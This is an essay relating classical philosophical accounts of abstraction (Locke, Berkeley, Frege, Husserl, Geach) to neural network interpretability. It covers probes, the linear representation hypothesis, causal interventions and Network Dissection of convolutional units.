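# Abstraction as selective attention, and how to test for it in neural networks

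## The classical account and what it would mean for a neural network

In the philosophy of mind, abstraction is the process of forming a general idea from particular things. In the textbook case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* presents it, someone looks at white things of different shapes and sizes, ignores their differences, and so arrives at the idea of whiteness. On this account, abstraction is mostly a matter of attending to one property of a thing and ignoring the others, where a property is anything true of the thing, such as being white or being in Europe.

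Philosophers have argued over the classical account of abstraction for more than three centuries. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day image classifiers and language models, give it a new application because they also put different things under one label. Researchers can record every number a network computes in doing so. Whether anything in those numbers counts as abstraction depends on which of the classical authors' claims we use as the standard.

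### Locke and Berkeley

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind* (a chapter of his 1689 *Essay*) that names would be endless if every particular idea had its own. The mind avoids this by taking an idea it got from a particular object and considering it apart from the time, the place and any other ideas that came with it. For example, someone might see in chalk or snow today the same colour they saw in milk yesterday. The mind, Locke wrote, "considers that appearance alone", makes it a representative of everything of the kind, and names it whiteness. The stored appearance then serves as the standard that a new thing must match to count as white.

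A later chapter, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, gives a rather different account. Locke says that children begin with ideas of individuals, such as the nurse and the mother. When they have met more people, they form the idea of man without making anything new. They take their complex ideas of Peter and James, Mary and Jane, leave out what is peculiar to each, and keep what is common to all. Repeating the process produces more general ideas. Leaving out the human shape and a few other properties gives the idea of an animal, a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion. Leaving out sense and motion as well gives the idea of a living thing, and so on up to "being" and "thing". Each more general idea is a part of the less general ones below it, so nobody could recover Peter's height from the idea of man. Sánchez-Dorado (2025) reports in *Abstraction as Strategy for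 Worldmaking* that recent philosophers of science still commonly understand abstraction as the omission of irrelevant features, a view she rejects.

Both stories assume that whiteness is already available to be considered on its own. Locke thought the senses make it available. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, he wrote that qualities are blended together in things themselves, but the ideas they produce enter the mind "simple; and unmixed". The coldness and hardness of a piece of ice, he wrote, are as distinct in the mind as the smell and whiteness of a lily. A camera does not separate qualities in this way. The value of a single pixel depends on the colour of the surface, the lighting and the angle all at once, so a network that starts from pixels has to separate the qualities itself.

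The Irish philosopher George Berkeley denied that anyone has abstract ideas of Locke's kind (his best-known target was the idea of a triangle that is of no particular sort). He therefore had to explain how a proof about one triangle can hold for all of them. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he considers a geometer who proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, using a diagram of a triangle that has a right angle and two equal sides. The proof does not rely on the right angle or the equal sides, so it would still hold if the angle were oblique and the sides unequal. This is why the geometer may extend it to every other triangle.

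Berkeley added a concession in the second edition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* dates to 1734. He granted that someone can think of a figure "merely as triangular" without attending to the sizes of its angles or how its sides compare; "so far he may abstract". The geometer's idea still has all its properties, including the right angle, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that angle. Berkeley's example also provides a way to test whether a conclusion depends on a property, by varying the property and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Researchers apply much the same test when they alter one part of a network's internal state and observe the output.

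Scholars disagree about whether Locke himself had selective attention in mind. Stuart, in an article on Locke's remarks about attention, holds that he did and counts Winkler and Ayers on the same side; Walmsley and Ott deny it. The texts can support both readings, since considering an appearance alone sounds like attending to it, while leaving things out of an idea sounds like making a new idea with less in it. Locke's definition of attention does not settle the matter. He wrote that ideas receive attention when the mind takes notice of them and registers them in memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean that attending is just a way of thinking, as strolling is a way of walking, with no mechanism of its own. In the version of his view given by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* (2009), the ideas that get attention are the ones selected for additional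 processing. This version is easier to apply to a machine because it does not mention awareness, so one can ask whether it fits without first deciding whether the machine is conscious.

### Discarding, separating and selecting

Locke's texts support three different claims, which people easily confuse. For the study of neural networks, this matters more than which reading of Locke is right.

*Discarding* means that the result of abstraction no longer carries the other properties. This is how Locke gets from the idea of Peter to the idea of man. *Separating* keeps all the properties but gives each its own place, so that we can read or change one without disturbing the others. Locke's example is ice, whose coldness and hardness are distinct in the mind. *Selecting*, which is what Berkeley's geometer does, means that on a given occasion only one of the properties present affects the output.

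Discarding, separating and selecting properties are different operations. Suppose a museum clerk fills in a card for a white porcelain cup. If she writes only "white", she discards the material and weight, and later readers can't recover them from the card. If she records colour, material and weight in separate boxes, she separates the properties and can correct the weight without changing the rest. A colleague who then shelves the collection by colour, looking only at the colour box, is selecting. The other properties remain on the card, so he can shelve by weight tomorrow. He could also select by colour from a photograph of the cup, where colour, material and lighting mix in every patch of the image, so selecting doesn't require anyone to have separated the properties first.

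Locke's test for abstraction was behavioural. He argued that animals do not abstract because they show no use of general signs. Berkeley objected that this assumes anyone who uses general words must have general ideas, whereas a word could become general by standing indifferently for many particular ideas. The objection is stronger for networks. An image classifier that prints "white" for chalk, snow and milk passes Locke's test, but it could do so by discarding, separating, selecting, or using a long memorised list of white things. Telling these apart requires examining how the network gets from the image to the word.

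### Layers, vectors and readouts

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers and produces another list. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the input $x$ is $a^{(0)}$, each further layer computes $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last of these is the output. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. A layer with a thousand neurons thus turns every input into a vector of a thousand activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. That vector is what "representation" will mean from here on: the activations a network produces for one input at one layer. (Joshi and colleagues use the word for what results after a further change of coordinates.)

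A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the neurons, such as "neuron 1 up by two, neuron 7 down by one, the rest unchanged". A linear readout measures how far a representation lies along a direction by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the products. It then checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. When researchers train a linear readout to detect a property, they call it a probe. Linear readouts matter because neurons in the next layer typically also start by computing a weighted sum of the activations they receive, so the rest of the network can easily extract whatever a linear readout can.

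One consequence is that discarding is always a claim about a particular layer. The colour of an object is present in the image that enters the network, and a later layer may or may not still carry it. (Locke's story has the same shape. Forming the idea of man does not make the child forget Peter.)

### Four objects

The rest of the argument uses four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Suppose we want to abstract shape. A representation discards colour if both squares produce the same vector and both circles produce another. It separates shape from colour if changing the shape moves the vector in one way whatever the colour, and changing the colour moves it in another way whatever the shape. A network selects shape on a given occasion if the representation contains both properties but changing the colour would not change the output.

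Here are four ways in which a very small layer might represent the objects. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Object | Colour discarded | One neuron for colour, one for shape | Both properties spread over both neurons | One neuron per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1) | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
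| Blue circle | (−1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

If the layer discards colour, no readout can tell red from blue. If each property has its own neuron, the separation is easy to see. The properties are just as separate when both are spread over both neurons, but this is much harder to spot. Neither neuron tracks colour or shape, so someone who inspected them one at a time might well conclude that the layer had mixed the two. Yet the sum of the activations is 2 for both red objects and −2 for both blue ones, and the first activation minus the second is 2 for squares and −2 for circles. Each property has its own direction, but these directions don't line up with the neurons.

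The code with one neuron per object is the memorised list. It resembles a language with a separate name for every particular thing, which Locke thought impractical. All four vectors are equally far from one another, so the red square is no closer to the red circle than to the blue circle. A linear readout can still decode colour, since weights of (1, 1, −1, −1) give 1 for red and −1 for blue. But a readout fitted on the squares alone, with weights (1, 0, −1, 0), gives zero for both circles, so it cannot tell them apart by colour.

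This is the difference that the *linear representation hypothesis* is about. According to the hypothesis, a network encodes a property along a consistent direction. For colour in the running example that means

$$h(\text{red}, s) - h(\text{blue}, s) \approx v_{\text{colour}}$$

where $h$ is the representation, $s$ is either shape, and $v_{\text{colour}}$ is the same vector for both. The two codes with two neurons satisfy this exactly. The step from blue to red is (2, 0) for squares and for circles in one of them, and (2, 2) for squares and for circles in the other. In the memorised list the step is (1, 0, −1, 0) for squares and (0, 1, 0, −1) for circles, and these are at right angles. (The parallelism score puts a number on exactly this comparison.) So a property can be linearly readable without having a consistent direction, and a successful probe is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than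 it may look. Nor does an unsuccessful linear probe show that a layer has discarded a property. In the code with one neuron for colour and one for shape, the two numbers fully determine whether an object is "a red square or a blue circle", and no single straight line puts those two objects on one side and the other two on the other.

If the hypothesis holds for both colour and shape at some layer, that is good evidence that the network separates the two there. It doesn't show which of them the network then uses.

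The example needs all four objects. A researcher who had only red squares and blue circles could not tell whether a layer keeps colour or shape, because each colour would always appear with the same shape. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models. Testing whether a model treats sentiment independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. Locke chose his examples well in this respect, since chalk, snow and milk have little in common apart from their colour.

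### What "feature" means

The word "feature" has several meanings in the literature on networks, and some confusion comes only from this. Philosophers often mean a property of the object, as when they speak of the common features of white things. Some interpretability researchers (who study what the parts of a trained network do) use it only for a part of a representation that a human can understand. Joshi and colleagues mean simply a subspace of the representation (a direction or a set of directions taken together), and they leave it to experiment whether a given subspace means anything.

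The usage from here on is close to theirs. Red is a property of the square. A feature is a part of the network's representation, whether a neuron, a direction, a subspace or an element of a learned dictionary, that somebody has proposed, perhaps wrongly, as the carrier of a property.

### Present in the representation, or used

Discarding and separating concern what is in a representation, but selecting concerns what the network does with it, so inspecting the representation is not enough to detect it. For example, suppose a network uses the code with one neuron for colour and one for shape, and receives the question "what shape?" or "what colour?" at a later layer. The output depends on the first number when the question is about colour and on the second when it is about shape. The four vectors are the same in both cases, so measuring them alone cannot show which number the network is using.

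Joshi and colleagues generalise this into a rule about evidence, using the example of refusal, where a language model declines a request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal, since something earlier in the network might cause both. To support a claim about influence, the researcher must intervene by replacing the representation with another and checking whether the rate of refusal changes. They also point to cases in which a probe detects a property accurately but pushing the representation along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. With the four objects, a researcher would ask the equivalent of Berkeley's question about the right angle by setting the colour part of the network's representation of the red square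 to its value for blue and checking whether the output is still "square".

### The attention layer of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose best-known component is called attention. This component does a different job from the selective attention that the classical account uses to explain abstraction, so its presence does not show that transformers abstract.

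A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in a text, roughly one per word or piece of a word. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result to the position's own vector. In the phrase "the red square", such a layer may copy information about "red" into the vector at "square". The weights select positions in the text, whereas Locke and Berkeley were concerned with selecting one property among several that belong to the same thing. In this example the layer does the reverse of abstracting, because it adds a property to the vector at "square".

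An attention layer could still take part in selecting, because the transformation it applies before copying can let some directions through and block others. For example, a layer might pass on an object's shape but not its colour. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular layer does this, as they would be for any other component.

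## Philosophical arguments for and against the account

The main argument for abstraction has always been that empiricists need it to explain general ideas. They hold that ideas come from experience, which presents only particular things, yet people think about whiteness and triangles in general. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, find the same appeal to abstraction in Thomas Reid in 1785 and in Bertrand Russell in 1912, who wrote that by seeing many white patches we learn to abstract the whiteness they share. They also complain that it has never been clear how the process works. Philosophers mostly relied on introspection, and Locke and Berkeley reached different answers that way.

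None of this helps if the process is impossible, and critics from Berkeley onwards have argued that it is.

### Berkeley on the general triangle

Berkeley's first objection is to Locke's claim that the general idea of a triangle takes some pains to form, since it must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley asked his readers to look for such an idea in their own minds. He also doubted that children must combine "numberless inconsistencies" before they can talk about their sugar-plums.

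An appeal to introspection persuades only those who find what Berkeley found. Baxter (1997), in *Abstraction, Inseparability, and Identity*, reconstructs an argument that does without it:

1. An idea of a triangle is itself a triangle, because ideas resemble what they represent.
2. The abstract idea keeps what all triangles share and drops the rest, so it is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene.
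3. Every triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene.
4. So the abstract idea both is and is not one of the three.

The first premise sounds odd now, but Locke did hold that ideas of qualities such as shape resemble the qualities themselves, and he called diagrams on paper copies of the ideas in the mind. Baxter thinks Locke could avoid the conclusion by denying the third premise for triangles that exist only as objects of thought. He aptly compares such objects to characters in a story. A novel may never mention its heroine's height, but it doesn't follow that she has no height.

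The first premise is false for a neural network, because a vector of activations has no sides or angles. When a layer discards the colour of the four objects, the vector (1) stands for a square and nothing in it stands for a colour. The vector does not thereby represent the square as colourless, just as a museum card that reads only "white" does not describe a cup as weightless. The objection therefore works only if ideas are like pictures. Even then it may fail, since several commentators whom Baxter cites think that an image can leave some of its properties undetermined.

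### Inseparable qualities

Berkeley's second objection is harder to answer. He accepted that he could think of the smell of a rose without the rose, or of a human trunk without its limbs, because these can exist apart. But he denied that anyone could conceive separately of qualities that cannot exist separately, such as motion and the moving body. Ott (2004), in *The Cartesian Context of Berkeley's Attack on Abstraction*, takes the argument to rest on a principle common at the time, that nobody can conceive the impossible. A triangle of no particular kind is impossible, so nobody can conceive one.

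Baxter doubts that Locke accepted this principle, and he thinks it leaves the main point unexplained: why should impossibility in the world carry over into thought? He finds the missing step in David Hume, who took up Berkeley's side of the quarrel. With Hume's step added, the argument runs:

1. In a given scalene triangle, being triangular cannot exist apart from being scalene.
2. Things that cannot exist apart are one and the same thing.
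3. So this triangle's triangularity is the same quality as its scaleneness.
4. So thinking of its triangularity without its scaleneness would be thinking of a quality without thinking of it.

This also threatens the more charitable reading of Locke, on which abstraction is selective attention and removes nothing from the idea. If we replace "thinking of" with "attending to" in the last line, the contradiction remains. Baxter sees one way to avoid it, which is to say that a person considers the whole triangle *as triangular* and not *as scalene*, rather than that the person attends to some qualities and not others. He thinks this may have been Berkeley's own solution, and it fits well with Berkeley's concession about the geometer. Ott likewise points out that selective attention, as Berkeley once described it in his notebooks, doesn't produce a second idea.

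The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is difficult to believe. Isosceles triangles are triangular without being scalene, so the two qualities seem easy to separate. Baxter replies on behalf of Berkeley and Hume that they denied that two triangles ever literally share a quality. On their view, each triangle has its own triangularity, and a scalene triangle's triangularity never occurs without its scaleneness. The position is consistent, but it has little bearing on machines, where the question is how a response varies over many inputs. If a network's output is the same for scalene, isosceles and equilateral triangles but changes for squares, then it tracks triangularity and does not depend on the lengths of the sides, whether or not the two are identical within a single triangle.

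The objection does leave behind a limit on testing. A figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles, so no collection of such figures could reveal which of the two a network responds to. (An experimenter could rub out the corners, but then the figures would no longer be triangles.)

### Frege's cats

Edmund Husserl's *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891) used abstraction to explain number. Husserl thought that someone who counts a group of things disregards their particular properties and relations and treats each one merely as a "something". The logician Gottlob Frege replied in his *Review of Dr. E. Husserl's Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1894) with the example of a black cat and a white cat sitting side by side. In the passage, quoted in Hill's *Frege's Attack on Husserl and Cantor* (1994), we stop attending to the cats' colour "and they become colourless", we stop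 attending to their posture and they no longer sit, and so on until each cat is a "bloodless phantom".

Frege's criticism is partly unfair to Husserl, who had written that abstracting from a property means only not attending to it, and that the property does not disappear. Frege conceded in the same review that Husserl vehemently denied that the mind alters its objects. Hill points out that ten years earlier Frege himself had said that a white cat stays white whether or not anyone thinks about its colour. Hill argues that Frege's real target was the mathematician Georg Cantor, who defined the number of a set by abstracting from the nature and order of its elements.

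But there is a better argument mixed in with the mockery:

1. To get from two cats to the number two, one must disregard whatever distinguishes them.
2. If one leaves some difference in place, one still has a black cat and a white cat, or a left cat and a right cat, and not two bare units.
3. If one leaves no difference in place, nothing makes them two.
4. So disregarding their properties never yields the number two.

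Dean Buckner (2002), in *The black and white cats (Frege #2)*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, replies that Frege treats meanings as if they were objects. People understand the sentence "something is different from something", although the word "something" means the same both times. The difference comes from the relation "is different from", so we need not look for it in either "something". This reply explains how we can understand numerical difference in general, but it abandons Husserl's explanation, in which the number comes from stripping away each cat's properties.

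Frege's dilemma has a close counterpart in networks. Suppose a detector produces 1 wherever an image contains a cat and 0 everywhere else, whatever the cat's colour or posture. If the next layer keeps only the largest of these values, it outputs 1 for either one cat or two. If it adds them, it outputs 1 for one cat and 2 for two. The detector ignores the same properties in both cases. The output gives the number of cats only if the detector's responses to them stay separate until they are added, which they do here because the cats are in different places.

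Frege was right that anyone who discards everything that distinguishes two things also discards their number. This is a serious problem for Husserl's theory of number, but not for the idea of whiteness or the idea of a cat, because the purpose of those ideas is to represent different things in the same way. The objection also doesn't apply to abstraction by selecting a property, which leaves the other properties in the representation.

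### The charge of circularity

Husserl later gave up the empiricist theory for a different reason. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) he argued that if two things are alike, they must be alike in some respect, such as colour, and that explaining this respect by pointing to a further likeness starts an infinite regress.

Laurence and Margolis give the modern form of the argument, using snowballs. In outline:

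1. To form the idea of white from snowballs, the mind must pick out their whiteness from their coldness and their roundness.
2. It can pick out their whiteness only if it already represents them as white.
3. So forming the idea of white requires already having it.

The obvious reply, which they consider, is to deny the second premise and suggest that the mind at first represents the snowballs only as individuals, as "this" and "that". But then it has no basis for grouping them. Even if it did group them, "this and this and this" would cover only the snowballs it had met, and would not determine whether they belong together as white, cold or round things.

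Perhaps the mind instead begins with particular instances of whiteness, such as this snowball's whiteness and that one's (philosophers call such instances tropes). It would then have to notice that they are similar. But any two things are similar in endlessly many ways, so the mind would need the idea of similarity in whiteness, which requires the idea of whiteness it was supposed to be forming.

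E. J. Lowe had earlier argued that the problem arises even before we attend to an object's properties, because nobody can single out an object without already classing it as, say, an animal. Laurence and Margolis disagree, citing evidence that visual attention can follow objects by their position and movement alone, and does so early in life. They think the object itself is easy to single out and that the problem lies with its properties.

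Their conclusion is more modest than Husserl's. They argue by inference to the best explanation that some general representations are probably innate, because every account without innate ones has such serious drawbacks. They still see abstraction as an important part of explaining how people get general representations, but they think it cannot have produced all of them.

How good is premise 2? It assumes that a learner must represent whiteness before its learning can be sensitive to whiteness, and a very small network is enough to show that this is not generally true. Take the code from the table of four objects in which both neurons carry a mixture of colour and shape: (2, 0) for the red square, (0, 2) for the red circle, (0, −2) for the blue square and (−2, 0) for the blue circle. Attach a linear readout with both weights at zero, so that its output is zero for everything. The training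 target is 1 for squares and −1 for circles. A standard training rule, gradient descent on the squared error, multiplies each object's activations by its error (the target minus the output), adds up the results, and changes the weights by a fraction $\eta$ of the total:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,[(2,0) - (0,2) + (0,-2) - (-2,0)] = \eta\,(4,-4)$$

With $\eta = 1/8$ the weights become (½, −½), and the readout gives 1 for both squares and −1 for both circles. Each colour appeared once with each shape, so the contributions from colour cancelled while those from shape added up, and nothing in the readout had to pick out shape first.

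In the example, however, somebody who could already tell squares from circles supplied the targets. Such help isn't necessary, since an animal could learn from which things taste sweet, and language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. But to learn to tell shapes apart, any system needs an input that varies with shape. If that input came from earlier learning, the earlier learning needed an input too, and so on back to a camera's pixels or the cells of a retina. These respond to light in the same way whatever it comes from, and the system did not learn that response.

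Laurence and Margolis note that representations in the input would be general even if they were not concepts. By that standard, even a pixel's response may count as general. The circularity argument then succeeds against Locke's claim that abstraction is the source of *all* general ideas, but not against the claim that a learner could get some general ideas, such as square, from examples.

### Geach on "coloured", "not" and "or"

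In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach called the classical account "abstractionism" and defined it as the doctrine that people acquire a concept by singling out in attention one thing given in experience and ignoring the rest. This requires experience to contain something to single out for every concept, and Geach argued that it often doesn't. A red thing has no colouredness separate from its redness that one could attend to while ignoring the red, and nothing in experience corresponds to "not" or "or". He concluded that people cannot have acquired these concepts by abstraction.

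The first of these cases is easy to reproduce in a network. Suppose one neuron measures how red a patch is, another measures how blue it is, and both give zero for grey. A neuron in the next layer takes the larger of the two values. It responds to red and blue patches but not to grey ones, so among these patches it responds to being coloured. Neither earlier neuron responds to both red and blue, so the later neuron computes "red or blue" rather than keeping an element it found in both. This supports Geach against Locke, because nothing was singled out. But it also means that a learner could acquire the response from examples without singling anything out, so the objection rules out one explanation of the idea of colour but not others.

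Being coloured and being red also differ from colour and shape in a way that affects later tests. With colour and shape, all four combinations exist. Nothing is red without being coloured, so an experimenter can change red to blue while keeping the patch coloured but cannot remove the colour and keep the red. (Being in France and being in Europe are related in the same way, and language models have to deal with many such pairs.)

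The neuron that takes the larger value already computes an "or", and a negative weight acts partly like a "not". The network can perform both kinds of operation before any training, without being shown a sample of either, which is roughly what Geach's objection about logical words would lead one to expect. It would be a stretch to say that the neuron has the concept "or". A person who has the concept can use it to join any two sentences, including sentences about subjects new to them, whereas the neuron computes one disjunction about one patch of colour. Geach's objection therefore succeeds, and abstraction from examples is at best an account of ideas like white and square, not of everything a person can think.

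### Buckner's transformational abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives the most detailed recent defence of the classical account in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). He argues that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to classify images, perform a kind of abstraction that answers two old problems.

Locke's problem is how one representation can cover examples with conflicting properties, such as scalene and equilateral triangles. Berkeley and Hume avoided this problem by letting a particular triangle stand for the rest, but they then had to explain how the mind chooses suitable examples and makes sure it uses only their relevant properties. Hume attributed the choice to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which presumably inspired Buckner's title.

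Buckner moves from triangles to chairs because triangles are too easy for these networks. Photographs of chairs differ in viewpoint, lighting, size and position, and the chairs themselves differ in design. He calls differences that do not affect a thing's category *nuisance variation*. He uses the term *transformational abstraction* for a process that converts examples, step by step, into formats that tolerate more and more nuisance variation.

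Filtering and pooling do most of the abstraction in a convolutional network. In filtering, the network slides a small set of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Pooling, in its most common form, then keeps only the largest result in each neighbourhood.

Max pooling can preserve the information that an edge is present while discarding its position. For example, the pixel rows (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), with 0 for dark and 1 for light, each have an edge where dark meets light. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives (0, 1, 0, 0) for the first row and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the second. Pooling keeps only the largest value, which is 1 for both rows and would be 0 for an evenly lit row.

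Real networks pool over small neighbourhoods, so each stage loses only a little information about position. Later filters combine edges into corners and curves, then into larger parts such as legs and seats, with more pooling along the way. A chair seen from the left and a chair seen from the right may produce quite different activations in early layers but drive the same later neuron. Nothing in the network has to represent a chair seen from both sides at once. This answers Locke's problem well, because responding to either of two conflicting patterns is different from responding to an impossible combination of them. It also shows that the "or" in the reply to Geach explains much of what Locke explained by leaving things out.

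Still, an architecture that could work this way may not do so after training. Pooling provides tolerance to small shifts in position, but tolerance to changes of viewpoint or design depends on the weights the network learns. Buckner's main evidence is how well such networks perform, including their record in identifying chairs in photographs and the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Using only its convolutional networks, without searching ahead, AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the next-best programs. These results are evidence that the networks cope with a great deal of variation, but they are equally compatible with a network that discards information about viewpoint and with one that keeps it throughout and has a final readout that ignores it.

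### The regress again, and the way back to examples

One reply applies Husserl's regress to the convolutional network itself. These networks group images by similarity and ignore their differences, just as the empiricists described, but similarity is always similarity in some respect. A network that cannot represent that respect would form amalgams of similar things rather than a representation of a property or an object. To represent properties or objects, it would need what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification: negation, plurals, and ways of marking that this is the same thing as that. On this view, networks could supply part of an account of concepts, and a second, more language-like system would supply the rest.

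As a claim about learning, this goes too far. In the example with squares and circles, the training targets fixed the respect of similarity, and the readout did not need to represent it. But the same example also shows how an amalgam can arise. Train the readout on only the red square and the blue circle. The same rule then gives the weights (½, 0), which are correct for both training objects. For the red circle and the blue square, however, the output is 0, halfway between the two answers. These weights are an equal mixture of the direction for colour and the direction for shape, and no amount of further training on the same two objects would separate them, since the error is already zero. So whether a network ends up with a property or an amalgam depends on its training examples. (Having a concept of an *object*, with identity and number, is a stronger requirement, and nothing in this example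 meets it.)

Buckner has had more trouble with Berkeley and Hume's problem of how to get from the general idea back to suitable examples. In his later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he appeals to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary written for a 2024 roundtable on the book, objects that this answers the wrong question. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had asked how, on Hume's account, the idea of a bell brings the idea of food to mind, when nothing in the idea of a bell records that food used to follow. A network that turns the idea of a bell into a picture of some bell does not explain that association.

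The objection is fair against Buckner's answer to Fodor, but less so against his answer to Berkeley, since producing a picture of a bell is very close to what Berkeley's account needs. The answer to Berkeley has a different gap. A generator that produced only brass bells would support the conclusion that all bells are brass. The geometer was justified in generalizing from a right triangle because the proof never used the right angle, and varied examples are at most a way of checking this.

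The commentary's other criticism concerns combinations. It cites tests that Lewis and colleagues ran on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP was correct over 92% of the time on single phrases such as "red cube". Its accuracy fell to 31.4% on new cases with two objects, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and to zero on new cases where the order mattered, such as "cube behind cylinder". The commentary also cites a study in which Conwell and Ullman had people judge 1,350 images that the image generator DALL-E 2 made from descriptions of simple relations. The images matched the descriptions only 22% of the time.

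These results are about systems that are now several years old, so they do not support the commentary's wider suggestion that no known transformer could account for human imagination. They do raise a question that the classical account leaves aside, which is how a mind or network keeps track of which properties belong together. Suppose a network keeps one number for "there is something red", another for "there is a cube", and likewise for blue and for spheres. It separates colour from shape cleanly, but it cannot tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Locke described how the mind separates properties, but he had less need to address this question because his examples usually involved one thing at a time.

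### Where argument stops

None of the objections rules out discarding, separating or selecting in a network. Berkeley's general triangle and Frege's cats are objections to discarding. Berkeley's fails once a representation need not resemble its object, but Frege's limits how much one can discard before number is lost too. Berkeley's inseparable qualities and Geach's "coloured" are objections to separating, and they apply only where two properties cannot vary independently in the world. Selecting is the least threatened, since only Hume's premise about identity counts against it. That premise concerns the qualities of a single thing, whereas selecting depends on what would happen to the output if something else were different. The circularity argument concerns how a general idea could first arise, so it has no bearing on what a trained network contains.

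Argument also cannot establish that any actual network does these things. The same small readout learned shape when trained on four objects and a blend of shape and colour when trained on two, so we could not tell which one a given network has learned from a complete description of its architecture and training rule. We have to look at its activations, and the simplest way to begin is to find out what makes a single neuron respond.

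## Inspecting what single units and dictionary features respond to

The oldest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most, and name what they have in common. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) applies this method to a network that locates objects in photographs. It shows the 16 strongest activations for each of several units in a late layer. Some units respond to human faces, and others to text or to triangular structures with windows. But the paper suggests that only a few units are tuned to one class of object, while many units together encode shape, texture, colour and material.

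People may name the same pictures differently, depending on what they hope to find. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) therefore used crowd workers to describe the units of two networks, one trained to recognise scenes and one trained to recognise objects. In both, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, although it was trained without object labels. So a network can learn to respond to a kind of thing that was never a training target, which counts against the stronger versions of the circularity argument.

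### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a calculation. They assembled a collection of images with 1,197 labels, including 11 colours, 47 textures and 32 materials as well as parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". A convolutional unit produces a map of activations, with one for each position in the image. For each unit, the procedure is:

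1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach this level.
4. For each label, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
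5. If the result is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that label. If several labels pass, keep the one with the highest score.

If $M_k$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ marks in an image and $L_c$ is the set with label $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where the sums run over images and IoU stands for "intersection over union".

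A cutoff of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and the label covers 1,000, they need to share only 77. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. The score also understates how well units detect common properties. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so if black covers 20% of them, a unit that marks only black pixels scores at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, and doesn't count as a detector. Keeping only the best label hides any other property the unit responds to.

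Human descriptions give a second set of counts. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, here trained on scenes, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the units that people could describe by the kind of property in the description:

| Layer | Units people could describe | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
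|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later analysed a deeper scene classifier and matched the 512 units of its last convolutional layer to 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

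These are old networks, but the pattern is informative. Colour units and object units occur in the same layer, which is some evidence of separating. The number of colour units falls from 45 in the second layer to 12 in the fifth, but this doesn't show that the network gradually discards colour, because a layer with no colour units could still encode colour along a direction that runs across many neurons.

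Bau and colleagues tested an earlier claim that random combinations of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. Yet the number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. Contrary to the earlier claim, then, training had aligned some properties with single neurons. A count of detectors therefore measures how visible the properties are to someone who inspects neurons one by one, and it can differ between two networks that separate properties equally well.

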